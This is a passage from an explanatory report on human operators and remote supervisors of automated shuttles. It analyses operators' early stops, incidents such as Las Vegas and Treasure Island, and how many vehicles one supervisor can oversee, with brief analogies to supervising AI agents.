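Operators may also have trusted the shuttle too little. Soft stops and circumventions were more common on curves, in residential areas and on roads without clear markings, which the researchers interpret partly as a lack of trust. Some of these stops may have been unnecessary, like the needless takeovers in Munich. Operators would have had difficulty learning which ones were, because once the shuttle has stopped gently, nobody can see whether it would have braked hard, slowed smoothly or carried on safely.

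The county's account suggests a lighter workload for the operators. John Zarbo, chief of operations at its transport department, told FFXnow in 2023 that the shuttle had done well around pedestrians "with very little interaction from the safety steward". In the first seven months, however, pedestrians were among the most common reasons for the events that coders reviewed. Zarbo gave no figures, and he was speaking near the end of the pilot, when the upgraded shuttle was running a longer route. An official might also not count a gentle stop at a crossing as an interaction.

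### The same habit in Ann Arbor and Detroit

Mcity reported in 2020 that the operators of two Navya shuttles on the University of Michigan's campus in Ann Arbor had developed a similar habit. They regularly stopped the shuttle by hand when, for example, someone was waiting at a crossing. The automation would have stopped too, but closer to the person and more abruptly. During the 18-month project, no operator ever had to step in because the shuttle had failed to act.

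Mcity says the operators acted early for comfort, not safety, and advises that they take over only when absolutely necessary. It gives no counts, so the size of the change is unknown. Still, its account rules out one explanation for a rise in manual stops, that operators were finding more dangers the shuttle could not handle.

Hard braking can hurt people, so comfort and safety are less separate than Mcity's wording suggests. Mcity had warned campus bus drivers not to follow the shuttles too closely because they could stop quickly. Fairfax County advised its riders to stay seated with their belts fastened in case of an emergency stop. Passengers' comfort also can't explain all of the soft stops in Merrifield. The shuttle had provided only 356 trips by June 2023, fewer than the number of soft stops in its first seven months, so operators were probably often alone when they made them. They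 may have wanted to spare themselves or the driver behind a sudden stop.

Operators in Detroit had more serious faults to anticipate. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week service early in the pandemic that connected two residential communities with a medical centre and carried about 1,500 older and disabled passengers. Over time, its four operators recognised patterns in the shuttle's malfunctions and began taking manual control before the malfunctions happened.

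Many of these malfunctions were tied to places the researchers could mark on a map of the route, where the shuttle often lost its satellite correction signal, steam rose from manholes, or parked cars blocked the road. A lost signal could make the shuttle brake without warning. The shuttle could also mistake steam for a solid object and repeatedly accelerate and brake until the operator drove it through. Operators especially needed to know these places because the screen showing the state of the satellite signal was above their heads, where it was hard to read while watching the road.

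An operator who took over early could prevent a passenger injury. In one emergency stop, a standing passenger lost their balance and suffered minor injuries despite holding a support ring.

But an operator who took over to avoid a hard stop could cause another when turning the automation back on. A soft stop largely avoids this risk because the shuttle stays on its route. Before turning the automation back on, a Detroit operator had to bring the shuttle to within 3 metres of its route and point it within 10 degrees of the right direction. If the shuttle had lost track of its position and the operator didn't notice, it could brake hard or turn sharply. In one severe case, it swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the operator off the seat.

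### Why neither count measures the software

A small calculation shows what anticipation does to the records. Suppose that a shuttle, left alone, would brake hard *H* times in some period. Its operator foresees a share *a* of these occasions and stops gently first. The operator also makes *F* soft stops on other occasions, whether from excess caution or because the shuttle would have missed a real danger. Then

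automatic emergency stops = *H*(1 − *a*)

soft stops = *aH* + *F*

Suppose *H* = 100 and *F* = 0. If the operator's share of correct predictions rises from 20 to 70 per cent, automatic emergency stops fall from 80 to 30 and soft stops rise from 20 to 70. The operator has become better at the job, and the software has not changed. But someone could conclude from the emergency stops alone that the software had improved a great deal, or from the soft stops alone that it needed help more than three times as often.

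The two counts can't determine the three unknowns without more information, but for Merrifield they give a range. Without its operators' help, the shuttle would have braked hard 148 times if none of the 449 soft stops prevented a hard one, and 597 times if all of them did. In that second case, a transit agency that removed the operator because hard stops had become rare might find four times as many as it expected. A count of how often experienced users interrupt an AI agent can be misread in the same way.

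Recordings from inside the software, like those the Munich team used, would narrow this range. Virginia Tech's recorder had no access to such data, so the coders had to infer from video why the shuttle or its operator had stopped, and they marked the reason for many events as unknown.

### Knowledge that stayed on board

The operators' early stops in effect identified places and situations where the shuttle drove badly. Hong and colleagues thought this information could help EasyMile improve its software, but found that neither EasyMile nor Transdev, which managed the service, provided a way to report it.

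EasyMile's monthly reports gave the time and type of each event, and its support staff heard about the unexplained emergency stops and promised the upgrade. But the company had no regular way to learn why an operator had acted. A time stamp cannot show that the operator had seen a pedestrian hesitate, or remembered that the shuttle always braked at that hedge. In Oxfordshire, by contrast, an operator could tell the engineers directly about a fault that caused harsh braking, and they fixed it.

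In Ann Arbor, Mcity's staff, the operators and Navya's support team communicated every day, but the operators still came to override the shuttle's normal behaviour at crossings, so contact alone may not be enough to prevent this. Mcity later recommended regular reviews of takeovers to teach operators what the shuttle was programmed to do and to help the manufacturer make the shuttle brake more like a human driver.

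In Detroit, the manufacturer refused to disclose the shuttle's operational data, so Zhong and colleagues had to rely on what operators had observed. The researchers could describe where operators took over early, but could not count the takeovers or check them against the shuttle's records.

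## Incidents that the operator on board did not prevent

Operators who knew their route could often act before the shuttle did, but a few shuttles still hit something or hurt someone while an operator was on board. This section examines what the operator could have done in each case.

### What an intervention needs

To prevent harm, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is about to happen, and have enough time to act. The operator also needs a working control within reach and the authority to use it.

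Engineers who study human error use similar lists. *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) adapts a model of nuclear control-room crews to people in automated cars. It divides a response into taking in information, deciding and acting, and lists factors that can weaken the response, such as divided attention, too many alarms or too little time. The paper is about private drivers, who seldom get special training, but a shuttle operator goes through the same stages.

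An intervention fails if any of the five conditions is not met, so better training helps little if the operator cannot reach the control. An operator with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each condition, given that the earlier ones are met, would meet all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

| Incident | What happened | Which condition failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, November 2017 | A reversing truck hit a stationary shuttle | A control within reach, and authority to drive by hand |
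| Vienna, July 2019 | A pedestrian and a shuttle collided | Unclear, as the shuttle may already have stopped |
| Columbus, February 2020 | A passenger fell from her seat when the shuttle braked hard | Noticing and time |
| Whitby, December 2021 | A shuttle left the road and hit a tree | Not applicable, as the operator was driving |
| Treasure Island, August 2023 | A shuttle and a car that failed to yield collided | Possibly time |

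### Eleven seconds in Las Vegas

The Las Vegas collision happened at 12:07 p.m. on the shuttle's first day of passenger service, with seven passengers on board. A food delivery truck was reversing across the street into an alley. The distances below come from Navya's incident report, which the NTSB checked against video from the shuttle.

| Distance from the truck | What happened |
|---|---|
| 45 m | The shuttle's sensors detected the truck and began tracking it |
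| 30 m | The shuttle began to slow down |
| 3.1 m | The attendant pressed an emergency stop button, with the shuttle moving at 0.56 mph |
| About 3 m | The shuttle stood still while the attendant and passengers waved at the truck driver |
| 0 m | Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit it |

The truck driver told investigators that he had seen the shuttle coming and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. He then looked left and waited for a pedestrian to leave the alley. When he looked right again, the truck hit the shuttle. Police cited him for backing into a one-way, exit-only alley.

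The attendant said he had pressed the button as a precaution. He thought about switching to manual mode, but he had very little time, and manual mode was not meant for emergencies. The controller was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. He did not fetch it, but waved and hit the window with his palm. The NTSB noted that easier access to the controller would have let him sound the horn.

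The horn probably mattered more than the steering. To drive away, the attendant would have had to open the compartment, take out the controller and switch modes. He would probably also have had to undo the emergency stop, which had turned off the motor and applied the brakes. If he had already been holding the controller, he could have sounded the horn at once. The truck took 11 seconds to cover about 3 metres, an average of roughly 1 km/h, so its driver would have had time to react.

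The attendant could also have used a control beside him to stop the shuttle a few seconds earlier. The shuttle was programmed to leave a gap of 3 metres, which is reasonable for a parked car but small for a truck that is still reversing. If he had stopped the shuttle 15 metres away, the truck driver might have had room to finish. But he would have had to predict how close the shuttle would go and that the truck would keep coming.

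The operator was already familiar with the shuttle. He had trained on it for ten days with an engineer from France and received more training in the three weeks before the collision. (The NTSB dates the ten days to January 2018, two months after the collision, which must be a mistake.) His regular duties included using the controller to load the shuttle onto a tow truck and park it. He had also driven 40-foot coaches for about three years.

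The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver reversing and expecting the shuttle to leave him enough room. It named one contributing factor, "the attendant's not being in a position to take manual control" in an emergency. Keolis had promised NHTSA that its attendants would be in such a position.

Keolis then told attendants to take the controller out at the start of every trip and keep it available, which put the horn and steering within reach. The NTSB mentions no change to the company's view that manual mode was not for emergencies, so an attendant with the controller in hand might still have hesitated to drive.

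### A button nobody pressed on Treasure Island

A week after the Treasure Island service began, an empty shuttle was crossing a junction where it had the right of way. A car rolled past a stop sign and turned left, and the two collided. According to the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency, the shuttle's logs show that it detected the car, tracked it and braked hard, but the attendant did not press the emergency stop button. The agency says that pressing it might have stopped the shuttle sooner and possibly avoided the collision.

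The agency does not give the timings needed to tell whether the button would have helped. If the shuttle was travelling at 12 mph and braked at 0.3 g, the average for automatic emergency stops in Merrifield, it would have stopped in 1.8 seconds, over 4.9 metres. An attendant who started to react when the braking began, and took 1.5 seconds to press the button, would have pressed it when the shuttle had slowed to about 2 mph and was 15 centimetres from stopping, so the button could not have shortened the stopping distance by more than that.

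The attendant could have made a bigger difference by acting before the software did, for example on seeing that the car would not stop at the sign. Merrifield's operators regularly anticipated their shuttle's braking, but they had months of experience on their route. Pressing the button would also have made more difference if the Treasure Island shuttle braked later or less sharply than the calculation assumes.

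The agency does not explain why the attendant did not press the button. The attendant may have been looking elsewhere, or may have felt the shuttle braking and reasonably concluded that it was dealing with the car. An operator in that position has about a second to judge whether the software's response is strong enough, and the braking itself suggests that it is.

The agency says a slight bend in the shuttle's programmed path through the junction may also have contributed, by leaving less distance for stopping. Beep changed the shuttle's settings at that junction and gave its operators more training on the emergency stop button. It then tested the shuttle for ten consecutive days and resumed passenger service on 27 September.

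### When the stop causes the injury

Shuttles stop when in doubt, but in Columbus, Ohio, it was the stop that hurt someone.

On 20 February 2020, an EasyMile shuttle carrying two passengers and an operator braked suddenly just after leaving a community centre in the Linden neighbourhood. WOSU (2020), the local public broadcaster, reported that a woman fell to the floor and suffered minor injuries. Nobody could explain the braking at first, but Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme behind the service, later found that a slight deviation in the steering had triggered it at 7.1 mph.

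The operator had almost no chance to prevent the fall. At 0.3 g, a shuttle stops from that speed in 1.1 seconds. To make a soft stop first, the operator would have had to foresee the hard one, and nothing visible on the street warns of a small steering error. Operators in Merrifield and Detroit learned to expect faults that were tied to a place or a kind of traffic, but nothing suggests that this fault was.

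NHTSA responded by suspending passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states, according to Insurance Journal (2020), or ten cities, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). The shuttles could still drive without passengers. NHTSA set out its conditions for lifting the suspension nearly three months later. The remedies included seat belts and more instructions for passengers. Smart Columbus was also working on adjustments to reduce sudden stops, though it said the adjustments would not prevent them entirely.

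EasyMile called the stop the safest response and pointed out that trams and underground trains brake more abruptly. A shuttle with a possible steering fault should indeed stop, but abrupt stops also injured passengers in Utah and Detroit. A hard stop reduces the danger to people in front of the shuttle but increases it for people inside, so an operator who presses the emergency button on a vague suspicion may also injure a passenger.

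Stopping can also put a vehicle at risk of being hit from behind. In Gothenburg, Sweden, a tram ran into the back of an automated bus on 25 May 2026, about an hour after the bus had begun carrying paying passengers. Sustainable Bus, a trade publication, quotes the local transport authority as saying that the bus braked and the tram hit it. A safety driver was on board, and nobody was hurt.

Sweden's transport regulator found that the safety driver had not taken control, according to magyarbusz.info (2026). The regulator concluded that nobody could currently guarantee the trial's safety, because the trial relied on the driver to take control in critical situations. Karsan, the manufacturer, said that the bus had followed its safety protocols and that the tram had been too close. Even if Karsan is right, a driver who saw the tram coming might have avoided the collision by cutting the stop short.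 But an operator usually responds to an emergency by stopping the vehicle, and deciding to do the opposite in a second or two is much harder.

### Conflicting accounts from Vienna

Early reports of the Vienna collision disagreed about whether the shuttle hit the pedestrian or she walked into it. On 18 July 2019, six weeks after Navya shuttles began carrying the public in the Seestadt district, a woman of about 30 suffered scratches on her knee in a collision with one of them. Silicon Republic's *Navya suspends autonomous bus trials in Vienna after collision* (2019) cites one account in which the shuttle struck her at 12 km/h and another, from Navya, in which she walked into its side. In The Local's *Smartphone zombie halts Vienna driverless bus test* (2019), a spokeswoman for the city's transport company says the woman was wearing headphones and looking at her phone, and that the shuttle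 stopped by itself after she walked into it.

The fullest account comes from Bornschlegl's (2022) master's thesis, *Re-assembling mobility for automated public transport*, which draws on interviews with one of the shuttle's operators and representatives of the organisations running the trial. They had concluded that the shuttle braked in time and had already stopped when the woman walked into it. Navya supplied several pages of data and images showing when the shuttle had detected her and when it had braked. The trial partners got permission to resume within about a week.

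Bundesministerium für Klimaschutz's *Testberichte* (2020), the Austrian ministry's compilation of test reports, lists one accident for the Seestadt shuttles in 2019 and one in the first of its 2020 entries. It doesn't give a cause or say whether they are the same event. The ministry says all its information comes from the organisations carrying out the tests. The conclusion that the shuttle was standing still rests on data from the shuttle's manufacturer, though it may well be correct.

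If the shuttle had already stopped, pressing the emergency button would have achieved nothing, and the operator could only have tried to warn the woman. Bornschlegl describes a more difficult duty that the operator had on every trip, which was to brake in time if the shuttle failed to recognise someone.

That duty leaves the operator very little time to check what the software will do. At 12 km/h, a shuttle covers 3.3 metres every second, while a stop at 0.3 g takes only 1.9 metres. If the operator waits one second to see whether the shuttle will brake, it travels farther in that second than it would while stopping. But an operator who never waits will stop the shuttle for many people it had already detected, and passengers will feel each stop.

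### A crash in manual mode

The most serious injury in these cases happened while a human was driving. In Whitby, Ontario, on 16 December 2021, an Olli shuttle went out of control, crossed the opposite lane, left the road and hit a tree. Today's Northumberland's *Durham Police* (2022) reproduces a police statement that the attendant, who was alone on board, had life-threatening injuries and that the shuttle was in manual mode before and during the crash. Durham Region Transit (2022) later said that the attendant was expected to recover fully.

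The transit agency added that the shuttle was not in service and that the safety systems used in autonomous mode were not engaged. Switching to manual mode therefore removed a layer of protection, and it also allowed higher speeds. The City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Case Study* (2022) gives the limits for the same model as 20 km/h in automated mode and 40 km/h in manual mode. Doubling a vehicle's speed quadruples its kinetic energy in a crash. Neither source gives the shuttle's speed in Whitby, and the agency does not explain why the attendant lost control.

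The crash is evidence against treating manual control as a fallback that is always safe, but it does not show that a supervisor missed a software error. The City of Toronto reports that Ontario's transport ministry suspended its approval of Toronto's separate trial after the crash, although Toronto's shuttle was not involved.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about jobs like the shuttle operator's in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control. She argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. People are often left to watch the system and take over when it fails.

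Automation makes that remaining job harder. Skills fade when people seldom use them. A person who has not been controlling a process also needs time to work out its current state. And if designers chose a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, nobody can properly check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

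The Las Vegas collision fits the argument that automation leaves people the tasks it cannot handle. The software managed the approach and the stop, but when the truck kept coming, the attendant had to respond and had no prepared way to do so. Fading skills do not explain this, because he used the controller in his ordinary duties. The Treasure Island collision is closer to the problem of supervising a machine that acts faster than a person can check it. By the time a person could tell that the braking was too weak, it might have been too late to do anything useful.

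The argument does not apply to Columbus. The stop there was over in about a second, which was too quick for any operator to intervene, however skilled or aware.

Bainbridge's warning that unused skills decline may apply more to future shuttles than to the ones in these trials. Operators in the trials took over often enough to get plenty of practice with the controls. A shuttle that could steer around parked vans would remove much of that practice, and operators would take over mainly in rare emergencies.

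### Did operators stop paying attention?

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the best-known early experiments on sustained attention to find out why radar operators missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists have since found the same decline in many monitoring tasks and call it the vigilance decrement.

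The shuttle incidents are poor evidence of operator inattention. In Las Vegas, the attendant had noticed the truck and was trying to get its driver's attention. In Columbus, there was nothing for the operator to notice. At Treasure Island, inattention is possible, but the agency does not say where the attendant was looking or how long the shift had lasted.

The Las Vegas collision happened on the first day of passenger service and the Treasure Island collision a week after service began, so months of uneventful trips cannot have made those attendants complacent. Inexperience with the route is at least as likely a factor. The decline in vigilance that Mackworth found sets in within a single session, though, so the early dates do not rule it out.

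A fatal car crash fits the research much better. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Feds*, an Associated Press report (Krisher, 2019), police found that the safety driver had been streaming a television show and looking down. The software detected Herzberg about six seconds before the crash but did not stop the car, because the system for automatic braking in dangerous situations had been disabled. That was far more time than anyone had in Columbus, and a driver watching the road might have used it to respond.

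Uber's car drove much faster than a shuttle and did not need help every few minutes to get around an obstacle. For shuttles, the glances that operators in Linköping failed to make are better evidence of an attention problem than any of the collisions, because researchers measured the operators' glances directly.

### Where the blame went

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that after an accident, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what it did, while the technology's reputation survives. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

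The five conditions can be used to test whether Elish's term fits. Blaming the operator may be fair if they could have noticed the danger, had time to act, and had a usable control and permission to use it. If any of these was missing and people still blame the operator, the term fits.

The Treasure Island collision is the closest match among the shuttles. The body of the agency's evaluation mentions both the operator's inaction and the bend in the programmed path, a routing choice that may have shortened the stopping distance. The executive summary leaves out the bend but keeps the statement that the operator "failed to engage the emergency stop button". Beep, which employed the operators and ran the shuttles, also carried out the investigation. Even so, the agency placed the other driver's failure to yield ahead of the operator's inaction, and most of Beep's fixes changed how the shuttle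 drove.

In the Las Vegas case, the NTSB described the contributing factor in terms of the attendant, although it was Keolis that kept the controller in a compartment. But the board does not assign fault, and it cited his position, not carelessness. The outcome was nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the investigation led from the attendant to the company's procedure, which Keolis then changed.

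Bornschlegl found that everyone involved in the Vienna collision held the pedestrian responsible, and that the shuttle's detailed data helped to remove any doubt about the vehicle. The technology escaped blame, as Elish would predict, but the person blamed was outside the shuttle. In the other collisions, truck, car and tram drivers took most of the blame. This is not necessarily unfair, because several of them had made mistakes.

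The Tempe crash is again the harsher case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and time to use them, but she had not chosen to disable the automatic braking.

### The rescues that nobody recorded

A defender of operators could object that these cases are few, mostly minor and chosen because something went wrong. When an operator prevents a collision, there is no damage to investigate. A single collision could therefore come from the only dangerous situation that arose, or from one of a hundred, with the operator handling the other 99. Incident reports alone can't show what share of dangerous situations operators handle successfully.

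Other evidence partly supports the objection. Merrifield had safety-critical events but no crashes, although the coders did not establish how many of the events the operators had resolved. Munich's safety drivers probably prevented a few accidents, but they sat at the steering wheel of a van moving at road speed, where intervention is more necessary and also easier.

Mcity's operators in Ann Arbor, however, never had to make up for a shuttle's failure to act. If that was typical of slow shuttles, there were few such interventions to record.

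NHTSA could have collected some of the missing evidence, because Keolis had to report near misses, which would include successful interventions by the operator. The reports would still depend on an operator or the company recognising an event as a near miss and choosing to report it.

The objection applies to estimates of how often operators succeed, but it is weaker against an explanation of why one of them could not act. On the first day in Las Vegas, the horn was in a closed compartment, and that is true however many collisions attendants there later prevented.

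## Supervising several vehicles from a control centre

A shuttle with its own operator on board saves no labour, since it needs at least as many staff as an ordinary bus and carries far fewer people. European transport companies are also short of more than 105,000 drivers, according to an estimate that Awan (2026) cites. Moving the human to a control centre would help, but only if one person there can look after several vehicles. *Fully automated robot bus in Tampere’s public transport system*, an article from the EU-funded transport programme CIVITAS, gives the lower cost of monitoring several vehicles from a remote centre as the reason for taking operators off a bus line in Finland.

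### Watching, advising and driving

Remote work with automated vehicles consists of remote assistance, remote driving and monitoring. *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024) uses SAE International's definitions of the first two and treats monitoring as a separate task.

| | What the supervisor does | Who steers and brakes | What a network delay does |
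|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches video and status data | The vehicle | Makes the picture slightly out of date |
| Assistance | Approves a manoeuvre, suggests a path or corrects a detection error | The vehicle | Keeps the vehicle waiting a little longer |
| Driving | Steers and brakes from a distance | The supervisor | Makes the vehicle respond late |

A supervisor may move from monitoring to assistance to remote driving within a minute, for example by noticing a stopped shuttle, suggesting a path and finally driving it. One person can monitor or assist several vehicles, but can remotely drive only one at a time.

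Delay matters most for remote driving, and it is why Navya's staff in Lyon only watched the Las Vegas shuttle. If the delay were half a second, for example, a shuttle at 12 mph would travel 2.7 metres before it began to respond, nearly the whole 3-metre gap that the Las Vegas shuttle kept from obstacles. Even a shorter delay would use up part of that gap.

Engineers have tried to make remote control less sensitive to delay. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) compares six arrangements. In one, the supervisor draws a path and the vehicle follows it without further help. In a simulation study, this coped better with delay than direct steering but took longer. In another, the supervisor corrects the software's model of the vehicle's surroundings, for instance by marking a detected object as harmless. This would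 suit a shuttle that has stopped for an overhanging branch. Researchers have tested direct steering far more often than the alternatives, so there is little evidence for them.

Brecht and colleagues also sorted the causes of 2,629 disengagements that companies reported in California between December 2020 and November 2021. About 79 per cent fell into categories that a remote operator could in principle deal with, such as faulty object detection or path planning. The other categories included broken actuators and general software failures. This share is a poor guide to how many accidents remote operators could prevent, because a driverless vehicle is supposed to stop safely before a remote operator takes over to get it moving again.

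Remote driving also takes time to learn. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed 183 errors by the Las Vegas trainees that made a safety driver take over. These errors occurred about once every 78 km on average and were most frequent during a trainee's first 200 km. Typical errors included braking late for traffic signs. Delay and the lack of physical feel for the car's motion added to the difficulty. A supervisor who only drives stuck shuttles around parked vans would get very little practice. If each rescue covered 50 metres, the supervisor would need 4,000 rescues to reach 200 km.

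### More than ten windows

Fox and Martelaro studied the company's remote operations centre as well as the attendants on its shuttles. Staff at the centre supervised several shuttles at a time using separate programs, and often had to keep more than ten windows open. Urgent alerts appeared only in a single tab of one application and made no sound, so a supervisor working in another window could easily miss one.

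Emergency calls from the shuttles went overseas instead of to these staff. Diagnostic data were not always available remotely, so people sent photographs through messaging services to work out what was wrong.

The study does not report how many alerts were missed or how long shuttles waited for help. The attendants still on board probably limited the harm, because they could see that the shuttle had stopped, talk to passengers and take the photographs. Without an attendant, a missed alert could leave passengers in a stopped shuttle with no staff aware of it.

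Fox and Martelaro recommend audible alerts for urgent problems, larger or additional monitors, and a clear rule about which person watches which shuttles. None of this needs new technology. The rule matters because two people sharing responsibility for ten shuttles may each assume the other has seen the alert.

### How many vehicles one person can handle

The number of vehicles that one person oversees is called the supervision ratio. A rough limit follows from how often the vehicles need help and how long each intervention takes. If a vehicle needs help *r* times an hour and each intervention takes *d* hours, it uses *r* × *d* hours of the supervisor's time in every hour of service. For *n* vehicles,

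load = *n* × *r* × *d*

and so

*n* = load / (*r* × *d*)

At a load of 100 per cent, the supervisor would have no time between calls, and vehicles would have to queue. In the simplest queueing model, where calls come at random and vary in length, the average wait is *d* × load / (1 − load). With interventions averaging two minutes, that is 51 seconds at a load of 30 per cent and 8 minutes at 80 per cent. A target of 30 per cent is cautious but reasonable, since the supervisor also has to watch the vehicles and keep records.

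The disengagement rates from the American trials then give the following ratios. The last column uses each trial's own average instead of the assumed two minutes.

| Trial | Interventions per hour | Vehicles at two minutes each | Share of time in manual mode | Vehicles at the trial's own average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Brothers memorial | 2.22 | 4 | 13.0% | 2 |
| Cary | 0.54 | 17 | 1.7% | 18 |
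| UNC Charlotte | 0.43 | 21 | 9.0% | 3 |
| Treasure Island | 0.34 | 26 | – | – |

The last column can be calculated without a separate figure for duration, because *r* × *d* is the share of time in manual mode. Charlotte's ratio drops from 21 to 3 because its average spell of manual driving lasted almost 13 minutes. If a company published only its disengagement rate, one supervisor could appear able to handle seven times as many of these shuttles as the full record supports.

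The same shortcut applies to a bus in Stavanger, Norway. Computer Weekly reports that it was about 85 per cent autonomous in 2022 and later reached 99 per cent. If those are shares of driving time, the human's share fell from about 15 per cent to 1 per cent, and the number of buses that one person could handle rose from 2 to 30.

Approvals would lower these ratios again. In Koppl, operators gave roughly 2.3 approvals per mile. Shuttles on Treasure Island covered about 2.9 miles per hour of service, so the same rate there would have meant six to seven approvals an hour. If each took a remote supervisor 15 seconds, the number of vehicles per supervisor at a 30 per cent load would fall from 26 to 7. The 15 seconds is a guess, but it shows that approvals, which disengagement logs don't record, could make up most of a supervisor's workload.

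Published estimates of the number of vehicles per supervisor vary widely. Grabbe and colleagues report that two companies, Ottopia and Einride, assume one supervisor for ten vehicles. They also cite a queueing study by Goodall, who estimated that fewer than 400 remote operators could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers, or about one for every 10,000. Goodall used a rate reported by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, one takeover every 17,847 km. Treasure Island's shuttles disengaged about once every 13.6 km, some 1,300 times as often. Grabbe and colleagues conclude that there is still no valid answer to how many vehicles one person can reliably supervise.

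They add that the supervisor can fail too. In their example, a vehicle needs help every 20 minutes, each problem takes 5 minutes to fix, and the remote operator makes an error about once an hour. A service that depends on both the vehicle and the operator then fails every 14 minutes on average. The inputs are illustrative, but planners who assume that every intervention succeeds will assign too many vehicles to each operator.

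The formula also covers only the time spent answering calls, whether from shuttles or AI agents. A supervisor with 26 shuttles and a 30 per cent load has 42 minutes left in each hour, or about 1.6 minutes to watch each shuttle. Nobody could watch a shuttle so briefly and still stop it gently before it braked hard. Merrifield's operators made more than twice as many soft stops as circumventions, and moving the operators to a control centre would have ended most of those early stops. A vehicle that does not detect that it is in trouble, like the Munich van, will not call the supervisor.

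### When every vehicle calls at once

All these ratios assume that vehicles need help independently. On that assumption, if 26 shuttles needed help at Treasure Island's rate, three or more would need it at once only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The assumption would not hold if the mobile network failed, because all 26 would stop together.

If a network failure caused 26 shuttles to call the supervisor at once, and each call took two minutes, the supervisor would need 52 minutes to deal with them all. The last shuttle would wait 50 minutes for its turn, compared with 6 minutes if there were only four shuttles. A manager who checked only the supervisor's average load would miss this problem, because one such failure in every 100 hours of service would raise the load only from about 30 per cent to 31 per cent.

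The two-minute figure is optimistic when the network fails, because the supervisor cannot reach a vehicle through that network. If ten shuttles had been using Charlotte's rooftop antenna, all ten would have had to wait for the same person to get onto the roof.

Other causes can also stop several vehicles together. Grabbe and colleagues mention vehicles driving in a column and large-scale weather, and crowds can have the same effect. *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026), an article in the Norwegian engineering magazine Tu.no about remote staff who watch many cars at a time, reports that several Waymo cars got stuck in traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Their batteries ran out, which more remote supervisors could not have fixed, and the cars had to be towed.

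A control centre therefore has to plan for its worst hour as well as its average one. It can keep extra staff on call, use a second network, as Beep did on Treasure Island, and send people to the route when a vehicle needs physical help. How long passengers and other traffic can wait depends partly on where the vehicle stops, because a shuttle can safely stand for half an hour at a bus stop but not in the middle of a junction.

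### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's act on autonomous driving, which took effect on 28 July 2021, first allowed vehicles without a driver but required a human to supervise them remotely. *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, by the law firm Luther, explains that a natural person must carry out the vehicle's "technical supervision" and be able to intervene in an emergency.

The law also defines a "minimal risk condition" for when something goes wrong. In the wording that a parliamentary committee recommended to the Deutscher Bundestag, this is a standstill in the safest possible place, and either the vehicle or the technical supervisor can bring it about. An emergency stop button on board, by contrast, halts the shuttle wherever it is.

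Germany has separate rules for remote assistance and remote driving. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service, lists a 2022 ordinance with detailed approval rules for Level 4 vehicles and a 2025 ordinance that allows people to drive vehicles remotely. Level 4 vehicles may run only in operating areas that the authorities have approved. *Remote Assistance*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gives the example of a vehicle that stops behind parked cars. A person in the control centre helps it cross a solid line to get past, but the vehicle still does the driving. Being blocked by parked cars was also the most common reason operators took over on Treasure Island.

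Neither the requirement for a human supervisor nor German experience so far shows how many vehicles one person can supervise. According to the research service, many cities have public-transport trials, but manufacturers have not introduced Level 4 vehicles in significant numbers. Studies and companies mainly blame the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards, which prevents manufacturers from selling the same vehicle in different countries.

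DLR researchers have tried to establish what the supervisor's job would involve. In *A Helping Human Hand*, Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues (2022) compiled 74 core scenarios for the remote operation of automated public transport, organised by who interacts with whom. They interviewed and observed control-centre staff, analysed videos of real road events and interviewed safety operators from automated vehicles. Brecht and colleagues take examples from related work, including a double-parked vehicle, difficult weather and a construction site missing from the map, all of which also appear in the shuttle trials.

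The catalogue can help designers decide which controls and information a supervisor needs, but not how many supervisors to hire, because it lists kinds of events without their frequencies. The trial logs give frequencies, but often under labels too vague to show what help was needed. Kettwich and colleagues say that their catalogue is not exhaustive and needs validation for particular kinds of remote operation.

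A larger centre could divide the work. Grabbe and colleagues describe a split between a dispatcher, who monitors the fleet and handles communication, and a remote operator, who approves manoeuvres or takes control. The dispatcher would then still be watching the other vehicles while the remote operator was busy with one.

### Services with nobody on board in 2026

Companies and broadcasters use "driverless" loosely. In June 2026, Beep started a free shuttle on a route of about a mile in Atlanta. WSB-TV's *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets* (2026) says that drivers will not be on board, but then explains that an attendant always is, ready to take manual control and in contact with Beep's command centre. The attendant does essentially the same job as Beep's operators did on Treasure Island. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but they are cars, not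 shuttles on a fixed route.

In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) stated that fully autonomous passenger services had yet to launch in Europe. This was true of London, but unless the committee meant only taxi-like services, it was wrong about Europe, where a public bus in Tampere had been running without an operator since June.

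| Service | Who was on board | What the control centre did |
|---|---|---|
| Tampere, line 301, from 24 June 2026 | Passengers only | Monitored continuously and could intervene |
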